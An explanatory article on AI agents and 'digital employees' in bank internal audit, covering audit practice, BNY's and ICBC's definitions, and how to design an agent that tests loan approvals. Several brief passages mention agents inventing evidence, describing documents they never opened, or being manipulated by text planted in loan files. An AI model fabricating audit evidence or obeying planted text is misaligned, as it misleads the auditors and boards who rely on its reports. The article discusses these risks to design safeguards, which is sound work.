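# AI "digital employees" that carry out audit work in banks

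## Internal audit in banks and the software agents now used in it

Internal audit is the department of a bank that tests whether the bank's rules and safeguards work and reports the results to the board of directors. Its staff take no part in the operations they examine, such as lending and payments, and have a right of access to any record in the bank. Some banks have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, running other programs along the way. A bank may call such an agent a "digital employee" if it has its own login, a defined job and a human manager. Banks have published little about how their audit departments use these agents, so much of what outsiders know comes from other parts of banking, government auditors and companies that sell the software.

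### Who checks what in a bank

Internal auditors usually test controls, which are rules or steps meant to prevent or detect errors or abuse. For example, a bank's policy might require that any business loan above €1 million be approved by a second officer, someone other than the person who arranged it, before the money goes out.

Banks divide the work around such a control into three lines, described in *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors. The first line is the business, which takes the risk and has to manage it. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which monitor risk across the whole bank independently of the business. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and gives the board assurance, meaning a reasoned statement it can rely on, that the arrangement works. In the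 imaginary bank, the two loan officers belong to the first line, the department that watches large loans belongs to the second, and the auditor who later checks both belongs to the third.

This only works if auditors have not built what they are testing. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), internal audit should take no part in designing, selecting, implementing or operating controls, although management may ask for its views. The chief audit executive, who heads the function, answers to the board or its audit committee (the group of directors that oversees audit) and can raise problems there without going through the managers concerned. In July 2026 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, updated its *Statement of Position* on the three lines but kept the basic division between them. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates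 Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the third line's job as independent assurance and advice, with no management responsibility and no power to make decisions.

External audit has a narrower purpose. An outside accounting firm examines the bank's annual accounts and gives an opinion on them. According to the Basel Committee's *External audit* (2026), the firm seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. If a loan was made without its second approval, the accounts may still record it at the right amount. The external auditor, whose interest in controls mostly concerns financial reporting, may then have little to object to, but the internal auditor would object to the missing approval.

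Supervisors are public authorities that can require a bank to fix the problems they find. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles* (2024) set minimum standards for their work and powers. Supervisors also check a bank's internal auditors. In its handbook *Internal and External Audits* (2016, revised 2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners to assess the audit function in every supervisory cycle. Their conclusions can change how closely they look at the rest of the bank.

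### One audit, from plan to follow-up

A bank's chief audit executive draws up an audit plan, usually for a year, based on an assessment of the bank's risks, and the audit committee approves it. How often an area is audited depends largely on its risk. The OCC gives the example of banks that audit high-risk areas every 12 months and low-risk areas every 48 months.

Suppose business lending is due. The auditors write an audit programme, the document that lists the risks, controls and tests for this one audit. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which use the name "engagement work program", require it to identify the criteria for judging each objective, the tasks, the methods and tools, and the auditor who will do each task. The chief audit executive has to approve the programme before work starts, and has to approve any later change as well. (That last requirement sits awkwardly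 with software that selects its steps as it goes.)

Each test in the programme is an audit procedure. To test the second approval, the procedure might be to extract every loan above €1 million that the bank paid out last year, select 60, compare the date of the second approval with the date of payout, and confirm that two different people arranged and approved each loan.

The information the auditor gathers this way becomes evidence only if it is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is more reliable when auditors obtain it directly, so they should pull the loan list from the payment system themselves rather than accept a spreadsheet from the lending department. The IIA considers information sufficient if it would allow a "prudent, informed, and competent person" to repeat the programme and reach the same conclusions. To repeat a test, which auditors call reperformance, that person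 needs a working paper, the record of what the auditor tested, on what evidence and with what result.

If 3 of the 60 loans show no approval before payout, each of the 3 is an exception, meaning a tested item that does not meet the control's requirement. The auditor has to find out what happened before reporting a finding. In this example, one approval exists on paper, signed in time but never scanned. In the other two cases, the lending system let officers approve their own loans while a colleague was on holiday. The finding is the conclusion about the weakness, here that the system permits self-approval. It needs a cause and a judgement of how much the weakness matters, which a count of exceptions does not provide.

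The audit report then describes the issue in the order the OCC lists: the established criteria, the problem, its root cause, its actual or possible impact, and a recommendation. Before the report is final, the auditor usually meets the manager of the audited department, who can correct factual errors and commit to a remedy. The final version goes to that manager, senior management and the audit committee.

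Follow-up can take longer than the audit did. Someone in the lending business takes ownership of the issue and agrees on a date for fixing it. When that person declares the work complete, management considers the issue closed, but internal audit must validate the fix before closing the issue itself. For a serious weakness, the OCC expects internal audit to test the repaired control over a period of time. In the imaginary bank, the auditors would wait for several months of new loans and run the approval test on those.

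### Samples and whole populations

The auditors tested a sample of 60 loans because, for most of the profession's history, somebody had to fetch and read each file, and sampling was the practical way to learn something about the rest. No rule sets the size of a sample. The OCC generally wants auditors to use non-statistical samples only in lower-risk areas or for stable processes with effective controls. Auditors use statistical sampling when they want to infer, with a stated reliability and precision, what the whole population looks like.

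The weakness of a sample shows when faults are rare. Suppose the bank paid out 4,000 such loans, and 40 of them, or 1%, broke the rule. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of the 40 is

$$\binom{3960}{60} \Big/ \binom{4000}{60} \approx 0.54$$

so the auditor is slightly more likely than not to see a clean result. To have a 95% chance of catching even one of the bad loans, the auditor would need to test about 290. And one bad loan reveals little about the other 39. In banking.vision's *Internal auditing and the use of AI* (2026), an opinion piece for bankers, the complaint about random samples is that they are often "blind to patterns". If all 40 loans came from one branch, or went out on the last day of a quarter, a sample would be unlikely to show it.

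Testing all 4,000 loans gives a count instead of an estimate and reveals such patterns. Other sources of error remain. If a second system books some of the loans, testing every loan on the first system's list will miss them. The data may also show that an officer clicked "approve" but not whether the officer read anything. Full testing also produces more false alarms than a small sample, where their number is manageable. A test that wrongly flags 1% of compliant loans would produce about 40 false exceptions among the 3,960 compliant loans, roughly as many as the real ones, and someone would have to review all 80.

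The usual remedy is to let software rank what it flags. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the Swiss Federal Audit Office, which audits government bodies, not banks. In the example, software takes 15,420 journal entries (individual postings in the accounts), picks out 127 anomalies and ranks 23 of those as high risk for the auditor to review. This is a sensible use of the auditor's time, but because the auditor looks at only 23 entries, the conclusion about the other 15,397 depends on the extraction, the anomaly test and the ranking all being right.

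### From audit software to agents

Auditors used software long before language models. Willig and Schreyer date computer-aided audit tools, programs that help auditors extract and analyse data, to around the 1960s. Commercial packages such as ACL and IDEA later brought full-population testing to many areas of audit. The same tools led to continuous auditing, in which the department monitors transactions and accounts on an ongoing basis, rather than running a test once per audit, and uses the results to update its risk assessment and audit plan. The OCC encouraged banks to do this in its 2019 handbook. With all of these tools, an auditor still had to choose each routine, set its parameters, run it and fit the output into the wider assessment.

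The simplest of these tools is a fixed script, in which a programmer writes down every step. A script might take the loan list, look up the approvals, and flag any loan where the approval is missing, late or by the wrong person. It gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data, and another auditor can read it to see why. But it cannot find an approval in a scanned memo that nobody entered into the database.

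Robotic process automation is software that repeats a set sequence of clicks and entries on a screen. For example, it can open the lending system and, for each loan, type in the loan number and copy the approval date into a spreadsheet. This helps when the auditor has no direct access to the data. But the steps are as fixed as a script's, so if a redesign moves a field on the screen, the software may stop or copy the wrong data.

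A language model, by contrast, is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. It can summarise a contract, write a database query, or classify a memo as an approval or not, without anyone writing a rule for that memo. But the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The banking.vision piece singles out report writing as the dangerous case, because the model will produce convincing sentences even when there is little evidence.

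An auditor using a chat assistant pastes in the memo, asks whether it amounts to a second approval, reads the reply and decides what to do next. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop and connects it to tools, which here means any program the agent may run, such as a database query, a document search or one of the old audit scripts. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and the inputs for it. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool, if the agent has permission to use it, and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then outputs another tool call or a final answer. Willig and Schreyer add two more components, planning (breaking a task into smaller ones and revising them) and memory (carrying information from one step or session to another).

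Given the approval test, an agent might query the loan register, compare the dates on all 4,000 loans and find 70 with no approval on record. It might then search the document archive for those 70, process the scanned memos, accept 59 of them as valid approvals, and draft a working paper with 11 exceptions. A script could do the date comparison, and if the agent calls one, that step is as repeatable as before. But the model replaces the auditor in reading the memos and in choosing the steps, which nobody has to write down in advance.

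How much of the work falls on each side of that divide is a design decision. Willig and Schreyer propose testing only through approved routines, which the agent would select and combine. Every tool call would be logged, and the auditor would set the scope and evaluate the results. They would start an agent with a single tool, perhaps a document search, and add others as the audit team gains experience. They illustrate the proposal with worked examples, but the Swiss office has so far run only early experiments.

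Suppose the imaginary bank's agent runs its test overnight and the working paper is ready in the morning. The 11 exceptions are easy to check, but the 59 cleared loans matter just as much, and a reviewer who looks only at exceptions will miss any loan that was cleared because the model misread a memo. The agent also needs supervision, which saves no time if the supervisor repeats every step and catches little if they read only the summary. Someone must also answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong. The IIA holds the chief audit executive accountable for the audit function's conformance with its standards, and Willig and Schreyer leave responsibility for the conclusions with the auditor, who may not have opened any of the 59 memos.

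## What counts as a "digital employee" in audit

Banks that use the term "digital employee" have no common definition of it, but they mean more than an agent that tests loans overnight under an auditor's login, with no name or manager of its own. BNY in New York and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) have described their use of the term at some length. ICBC defines a digital employee by the kind of work the software does, while BNY defines it by the software's place in the bank.

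### BNY's version

BNY, formerly Bank of New York Mellon, holds securities and moves money for other financial institutions. Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that the bank uses the term "solution" for a bundle of agents that each perform one specific task. A solution becomes a digital employee when the bank gives it a login and an email address, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment", as chief executive Robin Vince put it.

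BNY added these attributes step by step. In Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the software already has company logins and direct managers but is still to get email accounts. By October 2025, according to Axios, it had email accounts and performance reviews too. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*, from late 2025, mentions "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors". The longest list is in a Microsoft case study from May 2026, where each digital employee has a login, an avatar, a number in the staff directory, and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and checks the results.

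The number of digital employees at BNY has grown, though more slowly recently. McDonald (2025), in *BNY embraces AI with deployment of digital agents*, reported "dozens" in July 2025. BNY had more than 100 by October and 134 by early 2026, according to Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, a CNBC article. Microsoft reported nearly 140 in May. That appears to be the latest public count, and PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), from October, still draws on Microsoft's case study. Each digital employee is a package of agents that BNY has chosen to count as one, so the total is a poor measure of how much work the software does. It also doesn't show how many people the software replaces. BNY had 48,100 human employees at the start of 2026, down from about 53,400 in 2023, but its chief financial officer said the decline was "not really anything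 to do with AI yet".

Payments are the best-described job. BNY's staff used to make thousands of manual repairs a day to payments with errors such as missing country codes and malformed addresses. The bank first tried robotic process automation, but the scripts kept failing on its mixture of mainframes and web interfaces, and maintaining the bots created more work for the staff they were supposed to help. In spring 2025 the payments team and BNY's engineers built a digital employee for one narrow task. It reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment and calls a mapping service to determine, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. Then it validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a human to review. Microsoft reports that validations that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open payment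 investigations fell by nearly 80%.

Another digital employee handles client emails asking why a transfer has not settled. It classifies each message by urgency, pulls records from several systems, and drafts a reply for a human manager to check. Axios lists engineering and code repair as other jobs, and The Asian Banker's *BNY posts record results* adds trade settlement and data analysis. Microsoft also mentions reconciliation, anomaly detection and quality assurance, but does not explain how any of these work.

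Managers watch a live dashboard that shows the volume processed, cycle times, missed transactions and whether reviewers approved the output. BNY's head of talent, Michelle O'Reilly, is developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether work should go to an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. The process includes onboarding, scorecards and structured offboarding when a better version becomes available. Every agent must pass through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations before it goes live.

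Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and office software. OpenAI, which supplies it with models, has published a similar account (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies have an interest in reporting success, and neither account gives an error rate for any digital employee. The accounts are good evidence of what BNY means by the term but weaker evidence of how well the software works.

### ICBC's version

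The Chinese usage is older and seems to have developed separately. In September 2024, the bank ICBC, the technology company Huawei and the Beijing Fintech Industry Alliance published *大模型驱动的数字员工3.0建设应用白皮书*, a white paper on building and using "digital employee 3.0". They define a digital employee as an intelligent IT system that uses robotic process automation, AI and other technologies to imitate human work, and can assist or replace people in tasks within a particular field.

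The "3.0" refers to the third generation of digital employees. Version 1.0 was robotic process automation, used for tasks such as reconciling accounts. Version 2.0 added older kinds of AI, such as speech and image recognition, and could answer customers from a prepared list of questions and answers. Version 3.0 runs on large language models and agents, and can call the earlier generations as tools. A bank that adopts this definition may therefore have had digital employees for years before it used a language model. Under BNY's definition, the bots that its payments team struggled to maintain were not digital employees.

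The white paper also grades digital employees by how much they do without a person:

- L1: a person operates the software by hand, like any tool.
- L2: it carries out tasks that a person has already broken down, such as downloading financial statements in a batch every day.
- L3: it breaks down and allocates the tasks itself, and completes the work together with human staff.
- L4: it provides customised service at the level of a human expert.
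- L5: it completes the work independently.

In 2024 the white paper placed most of the industry's digital employees at L2 and L3. On this scale, a script that compares approval dates every night is at L2, and the loan-testing agent of the imaginary bank, which decides for itself to search the archive for missing approvals, is at L3. (The scale measures autonomy and says nothing about whether the answers are right.)

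ICBC and its partners describe a digital employee as essentially an IT program without human emotions or consciousness, and they say that personnel systems designed for people are hard to apply to it. They also observe that the names, faces and genders companies give these programs have mostly served publicity and made the programs easier to remember.

Even so, they want banks to bring digital employees into the personnel system. The human resources department would issue each one an employee number, through an approval process modelled on hiring, and could later freeze or cancel the number. The relevant business department would lead the building of each digital employee, and the technology department would supply the platform. Each department would base the digital posts on its existing list of human jobs, down to individual tasks. The bank would then score the software on business results,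 cost, quality of work, abilities, and security, much as it scores staff on performance targets.

The two banks end up with similar paperwork, but ICBC's definition would still cover a program that had none. BNY's definition is easier to check from outside because a login, a directory entry and a named supervisor either exist or do not, whereas almost any office software imitates human work to some degree.

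### An account, a post and a person

The phrase "digital employee" conflates three things a bank can provide separately: an account on its systems, a place in its organisation chart, and the status of a person with duties.

Having its own account is the least controversial part of the definition. If an agent works under its own login, the bank can tell from the system logs which records the agent opened and which its supervisor opened, and can limit or withdraw the agent's access without affecting anyone else's. If the agent uses an auditor's login, the logs may not distinguish its activity from the auditor's.

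ICBC, Huawei and the Beijing Fintech Industry Alliance also propose that, for each task, the software should have no more access than the person using it, and that the log should record who that person was. One purpose is to prevent a single party from completing every step of a transaction alone, which is also what a second approval on a large loan is meant to do.

That cap works well for a loan officer, whose access is narrow. It restricts much less in internal audit, because auditors have a right of access to any record in the bank. An agent that inherited all of an auditor's access could read payroll files and board minutes while testing loan approvals. An audit agent's access therefore needs to be limited to what the particular test requires, in this case the loan register and the document archive. The white paper supports this by separately advising banks to give digital employees only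 the minimum data they need.

A digital employee's account also may not identify the same system over time, whereas a human auditor's employee number always refers to the same person. BNY's AI platform, Eliza, can use models from several suppliers, and the bank says it integrates new ones as they become available. A digital employee could keep its number and avatar while the model underneath it changed, and last year's scorecard would then describe a different system. An audit file would need to record the employee number together with the model and instructions in use on the day of the test.

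When a digital employee has a place in the organisation chart, colleagues know whom to call if the software does something odd, and the bank must name someone to assign its work and look at the result. This may be the most useful part of the label, because large companies often have software that nobody owns. But BNY's managers describe the human's role differently. In Microsoft's account, the supervisor reviews output. In OpenAI's account, Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, describes the human operator as "the trainer or the nurturer of the digital employee", who is no longer the first to handle certain tasks. An auditor could do either, but training an agent well is not the same as checking what it found in a particular audit.

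Performance reviews partly carry over to digital employees. At BNY, reviewers were sending back some of the payments software's responses that were not wrong. Microsoft attributes this to habits left over from the old way of working. The team responded with what the case study calls coaching, recalibration and retraining, as it would with a new hire. An approval rate therefore partly measures how well the software fits its reviewers' expectations. In audit, such a measure could be misleading. An agent that cleared every loan quickly, in tidy working papers that nobody questioned, would score well on volume, cycle time and approvals even if it had missed every exception.

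Unlike a human auditor, a digital employee lacks the standing of a person. A human auditor has duties that come with the job and the profession. Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors are expected to be honest and to report even unwelcome findings. An auditor who invents a test result can lose the job and, if certified, the certificate. The risk of these sanctions is one reason a chief audit executive can rely on an auditor's work without watching every step.

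BNY's "offboarding" involves nothing like this. Switching off a faulty agent prevents further errors, and retraining may correct them, but neither is a penalty the agent had reason to avoid, as a person has reason to avoid dismissal. An agent might well pass a certification exam, but that would not make it a member of a professional body that could investigate its conduct and expel it.

Honesty is a slightly harder case, because some of what people want from an honest auditor carries over to an AI agent. Developers can train a model to report accurately, and testers can measure how often it describes a document it never opened; a bank should want both. But the resulting accuracy is a measured property of a system, like a scanner's error rate, and it can change with the next model. A duty needs someone who can be held accountable for breaking it, and for an audit agent that has to be a person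 at the bank.

This makes one claim in the white paper look doubtful. ICBC and its partners say that an advantage of giving software its own identity is that it separates the powers and responsibilities of digital employees from those of human ones. That is useful if it means that the logs record the software's actions separately from its user's. But if it means that some of the responsibility moves to the software, the bank has assigned responsibility to something that cannot bear it. Legal responsibility is a separate matter and depends on the rules that bind the bank and its managers. Elsewhere, the white paper describes a division that fits audit much better, in which people decide, supervise and direct, while the software suggests and executes.

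### Which software performs audit procedures

An audit agent is an AI agent that carries out at least one step of an audit procedure, whatever its bank calls it and whether or not it has an avatar, employee number or email address. Some digital employees do no audit work, so they are not audit agents.

BNY's payment-validation software has all of these but does not perform audit procedures. It corrects an address, and a person reviews the correction before the payment goes out. The software and the reviewer together form a control that belongs to the payments business, the first line. Internal audit would test that control. It might select 60 corrected payments, find out independently where each vendor is located, and check that someone had reviewed each correction before the payment went out. Microsoft's case study calls BNY's digital employees "auditable" because their tasks are so narrow,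 which is useful in software that someone else will audit.

The same software would count if BNY's auditors ran a copy of it over last year's payments to check whether the country codes were right, because the copy would be carrying out a step of an audit procedure. It would be a poor choice for the job, though. If the original had placed "York" in the wrong country, the copy would probably make the same mistake and report no exception.

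The checks that ICBC's ChatDealing assistant runs are controls within the dealing business, not an internal audit or part of one, although ICBC, Huawei and the Beijing Fintech Industry Alliance describe them as real-time audit and quality inspection. The bank's foreign-exchange dealers use ChatDealing to agree prices for corporate customers. Previously, a branch would telephone to discuss a trade and then go through online approval and quotation. The assistant brings dealers from the branches and head office into one chat, extracts the terms of the trade from their messages, and generates a draft order. During the chat, it also checks for money laundering, prices too far from the market, and problems in the customer's background. These checks exist to stop bad trades from going through, and the bank's auditors would have to test whether they work.

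Tools that belong to the audit department can also fall outside the definition. The Russian bank Sberbank has a chatbot and a knowledge base that help its auditors but test nothing, so they perform no audit procedures. The Italian bank Credem has a virtual audit adviser, which also falls outside the definition as long as it only advises. Advice on how to test a control may improve or spoil an audit, but the auditor still gathers the evidence.

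The line is easy to cross, however, sometimes without anyone deciding to. ICBC's assistant for corporate sales staff lets them query nearly a thousand business indicators in ordinary language. If a similar tool were connected to the loan register, an auditor could ask it what the lending policy requires and would only be getting help. But if the auditor asked how many loans above €1 million were made without a second approval, and copied the answer into a working paper, the software would have performed part of the test, because it had to choose the table, interpret "without a second approval" and write the query. Both uses happen in the same chat window, so a bank that lists its audit tools by product name could easily miss the second.

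An agent that reads loan files, compares them with the approval rule and drafts the exceptions is a clear example of a digital employee in audit if internal audit has specified the test and uses the results as evidence. This is true even if the agent runs under an auditor's login and disappears when the job ends. The classification depends on the agent's owner and purpose. The same agent would be a first-line control if the lending department ran it before each payout to catch missing approvals, and second-line monitoring if the compliance department ran it every month to monitor lending.

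The anomaly detection and quality assurance that BNY's digital employees are said to do are hard to classify for the same reason. Both activities resemble audit tests. Microsoft describes the digital employees as working under "human managers across the organization" and discusses them in the context of operations, which suggests that they belong to the business, but a job title alone is not enough to confirm this.

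### How common audit agents are

None of the accounts of BNY's digital employees described here lists internal audit among their jobs, though the bank may use them there without having announced it. These are the best-known digital employees in banking, but the accounts support citing them as examples of AI in payments, client service and software engineering, not in audit.

General figures on adoption do not fill the gap. The headline of PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, refers to pilots in banks as a whole. Computer Weekly cites Bank of England research which found that three-quarters of banks already used some form of AI and 41% used it to optimise internal processes. Those processes may include internal audit at some banks, but "some form of AI" includes much more than agents. The white paper quotes a forecast by the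 research firm IDC that more than 80% of banks would build and use digital employees by 2025, but the forecast concerned customer service and enquiries.

BNY's own figures on AI use vary widely depending on what one counts. At the end of 2025, according to OpenAI, 99% of the bank's workforce had been trained in generative AI, 20,000 employees (about two in five) were building agents, and more than 125 AI tools were in production. At about the same time, the bank had 134 digital employees, or one for every 360 people. An audit department's claim to "use AI" can cover an equally wide range. It might mean that auditors have a chat assistant for drafting emails, that two of them once tried an agent on old loan files, or that last quarter's report to the audit committee relied on an agent's tests.

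Only the last of these would show an agent doing audit work. To establish it, a bank would have to disclose which procedure the agent carried out, on how many items, who reviewed the results, and whether the final working papers relied on them. Internal audit reports are normally confidential, so the lack of such disclosures is weak evidence that no bank uses agents this way.

There is also reason to think that some departments are, because the component tasks are already routine elsewhere in banks. BNY's Contract Review Assistant compares supplier agreements with the bank's own standards and with regulatory requirements, a task similar in form to comparing a loan file with a lending policy. OpenAI reports that the assistant cut review time from four hours to one for each of more than 3,000 agreements a year. BNY's lawyers use it in their own work, so it is not an audit agent, but an audit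 department with access to the same platform would not need a technical breakthrough to build an audit agent.

At least one large bank has very likely tried this by now. Regular use, in which auditors rely on an agent's tests for conclusions that reach the audit committee, is probably still uncommon, but there isn't enough public evidence to estimate how common it is.

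## How an agent is given an audit procedure

A written audit programme leaves out much of what it takes to do a test, because auditors can work out the rest as they go. Suppose one line of the programme is to check that the bank pays out each loan only after an officer senior enough to approve that amount has signed the approval. The bank paid out 10,000 loans last year, and the auditors want to test them all. An experienced auditor could open the first file straight away and deal with odd cases as they came up. Before an agent can start, the audit department has to decide how to treat most of those cases. It also has to give the agent tools, access to data, rules for when to stop, and a fixed format for the working paper.

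### Turning the test into instructions

Most terms in the control need a definition. The bank "pays out" a loan when the money leaves, which may be days after the lending system books it. If the bank releases a building loan in stages, the first stage presumably counts as the payout. A "signed" approval may or may not include a click in the approval system. An officer's limit can change during the year, so the agent needs the one in force on the day of signing. The loan amount should come from the ledger, the bank's central record of its transactions, because the approval form only shows what someone intended to lend.

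With those choices made, the test comes down to two comparisons. If officer $u$ signed at time $a$, and the bank paid out amount $x$ at time $p$, the loan passes when

$$a < p \quad \text{and} \quad x \le L(u, a)$$

where $L(u, a)$ is the officer's limit at the time of signing. If either condition is clearly false, the loan is an exception, whatever the answer to the other. If neither is clearly false but at least one remains open, the result is "cannot determine".

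The third result, "cannot determine", is necessary because documents often lack the information needed to make a comparison. Many approval forms have a date but no time, so if a loan is approved and paid out on the same day, the form does not show which happened first. The department also has to decide how the agent should record a missing approval. One reasonable rule is to record an exception if a complete search finds no approval, since the bank should be able to produce one, and "cannot determine" if a file will not open.

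These definitions can change the result as much as the data can, so they belong in the programme that the chief audit executive approves. Without them, the model still returns an answer for every file, but it may accept a click as a signature in one file and reject it in the next.

### Tools, access and stopping rules

For this test, the agent needs tools to list payouts from the ledger, fetch a loan file, turn scanned pages into text, look up an officer's limit on a given date, and add a row to the working paper. The two comparisons can go in a short script, since checking whether one date is later than another doesn't require a language model.

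All of these tools except the one that writes the working paper should only read data, and only for the loans in the test. Running them on a copy of the files frozen on a set date is also safer. On live files, a lending officer who heard about the audit could add a missing approval overnight, and a second auditor repeating the test would get a different result for no visible reason. An agent with no tool for sending emails or changing records can also do less damage if a loan file contains text written to manipulate it.

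The agent needs a rule for when to stop searching each file, partly because a longer search makes it more likely to pass a loan that has no approval. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of mistaking any one irrelevant page for an approval. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 such pages is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. The rule might restrict the search to approval forms and committee minutes, and require the agent to record an exception if it finds no approval there.

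A cap on the number of tool calls stops an agent that would otherwise never reach an answer. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot system for financial firms in which a model was supposed to search for documents and then write an investment memo. In all four runs not interrupted by technical faults, one of the models kept searching until the software cut it off.

The whole run should stop if the loan list and the ledger disagree, or if an unusually large share of files fail to open. Either would suggest a problem with the data, which an auditor should look into before the agent fills in thousands of rows.

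Every row of the working paper has the same fields: the loan number, the payout date and amount, the approval date, the approver and their limit, the document and page, the result, and a short reason. The header records which versions of the model, instructions and tools the agent used. Each row should also quote the words the agent relied on, so that a script can confirm they appear on that page. A page number alone offers little protection against invented evidence, because a model can fill any required field with a plausible value.

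### Testing the 10,000 loans

The run begins with a reconciliation, a check that two records of the same thing agree. The lending system lists 9,988 loans, but the ledger shows payouts on 10,000, so the run stops. The ledger is more reliable here because every payment should be recorded in it, whichever system processed the loan. An auditor discovers that the other 12 loans went through the system of a small leasing company the bank had bought, arranges access to those files, and restarts the run once both the counts and the euro totals match.

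For each loan, the agent fetches the file, finds the approval, reads the date and the approver's name, and looks up the limit. The script then makes the comparisons. Four of the rows might contain the following:

| Loan | Paid out | Amount | Approval signed | Approver's limit | Page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0218 | 14 March | €420,000 | 11 March | €500,000 | 41 | Pass |
| 3377 | 2 June | €180,000 | 4 June | €250,000 | 17 | Exception |
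| 6150 | 9 September | €95,000 | Illegible | €250,000 all year | 63 | Cannot determine |
| 7904 | 12 May | €530,000 | 2 May, amended 9 May | €500,000 | 22, 88 | Cannot determine |

Loan 3377 is an exception because the bank paid out the money two days before anyone signed. On loan 6150, a stamp covers the signature date.

Suppose the full run produces 9,610 passes, 140 exceptions and 250 loans the agent cannot classify. Of those 250, 160 have a signature and a payout on the same day, 50 have missing or illegible pages, and 40 contain conflicting documents. The auditors may be able to settle the 160 together if the document system recorded the time of each signature. Someone has to review the other 90 and the 140 exceptions individually, and test enough of the passes to estimate how many are wrong.

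### A file with two approvals

Loan 7904 is one of the 40 with conflicting documents. On 2 May, an officer with a limit of €500,000 approved a loan of €480,000. The customer then asked for more, and on 9 May the same officer signed an amendment raising the loan to €530,000. A printed email filed behind the amendment, with the same date, is from a senior officer with a limit of €2 million and reads, "Fine with the increase." The bank paid out the full €530,000 on 12 May.

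The agent can read this file correctly and still return the wrong result. If it stopped at the first approval and took the amount from the same form, it would find a €480,000 loan, a €500,000 limit and a signature ten days before payout, and return a pass. If it also read the amendment, the result would depend on whether the limit applies to the €50,000 increase or to the whole loan. If the limit applies to the whole loan, the result would also depend on whether an email counts as a signed approval.

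The agent cannot resolve either question from the written control, so it should return "cannot determine", cite both pages, and state the two questions. An auditor then checks the bank's lending policy. If the policy applies the limit to the whole loan and requires approvals to be on the bank's own form, the loan is an exception.

Loans 7904 and 3377 each count as one exception, but the auditor judges separately how much each one matters. For loan 7904, a senior officer with enough authority knew about the increase and agreed to it before the money left, which cannot be said of loan 3377. In the finding, the auditor might treat 7904 as poor paperwork and 3377 as a sign that the payment system does not enforce the control at all.

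The auditor can add the two answers to the instructions so that the agent can settle similar files itself. But the new rule has to apply to every loan with an amended approval, including those that have already passed. The agent may have compared only the increase with the limit in some of those loans, without reporting any doubt. If the agent reran only the 40 conflicting files, the working paper would contain results from two versions of the test.

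### Connecting the agent to audit tools

The tools in this example are ordinary programs, and each needs a connection to the agent. Developers used to write a separate connection for each program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for agents to call software. Each tool comes with a name, a description, and a list of the inputs it needs. The limit lookup, for instance, would require an officer's number and a date. The agent receives the list of available tools, and its calls and their results follow a standard form. The Swiss fintech association SFTI (2026) calls MCP a de facto standard for such connections in a white paper on how customers' agents can reach financial institutions.

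Willig and Schreyer apply MCP to public-sector audit at the Swiss Federal Audit Office. In their design, the approved routines are analysis tools the audit team already has, which the agent can use unchanged through MCP. The team defines what each tool may do and under what conditions the agent may use it. Several agents can share a tool, and the team can reuse it in the next audit.

In one of their examples, which is close to the loan test, an auditor asks for the journal entries that violate key controls. The agent calls one routine to turn written policies into control rules, another to extract the entries, and scripts to check the entries against approval requirements, amount thresholds and the separation of duties. The first routine deserves the closest scrutiny because it does what the imaginary bank's auditors did by hand when they defined "signed" and "paid out", and a mistake there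 affects every entry.

Willig and Schreyer describe two other tasks. Before an audit, an agent could retrieve earlier findings and link them to current financial information in a briefing. At the end, it could gather the findings, summarise them and draft a report in the office's style. In their example of the second task, the agent turns six findings and four recommendations into a summary in four languages. These tasks are easier to delegate than control tests because an auditor will read the whole draft anyway, but will not reread 10,000 loan files after an agent has tested them.

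The article gives no accuracy, time saved or count of completed audits for the office's early experiments, so its lessons are mostly advice on design. It recommends preparing the data first, because many public-sector systems were not built for automated analysis, and having someone independent review the agent's activity. Willig and Schreyer also expect audit bodies that adopt a common standard to share tools, so that one team could adapt another's control test without deep technical knowledge.

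Sharing a tool between agents is attractive, but it also spreads the tool's errors. If the tool's description says it returns the approval date but it actually returns the date the form was scanned, every agent that uses it will get the wrong date, and the log will show a normal call. MCP makes it easier to see what the agent did, but the audit team still has to test each tool.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office was already promoting AI agents for audit work in 2025, when its paper *A novel digital audit workforce* suggested they could widen audit coverage and speed up the collection of evidence. Other public auditors are also at an early stage. In *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 institutions in 14 countries and the European Union, and found a gap between pilot projects and operational use, partly because of fragmented data systems. The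 four largest accounting firms are more optimistic. Willig and Schreyer's *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026) cites their estimate that agents will contribute 20 to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. This forecast covers the audit of accounts, not banks' internal audit.

### A vendor's account of loan testing at a bank

The closest public example to the 10,000-loan test comes from StackAI, which sells software for building agents. According to StackAI's *How to build an Internal Audit Testing Agent*, a user uploads an audit programme and a set of loan documents, and receives a completed working paper with pass/fail verdicts and flagged exceptions, along with the PDFs marked to show what the software verified. If pass and fail are the only verdicts, the agent would have to give one of them to a file like loan 7904.

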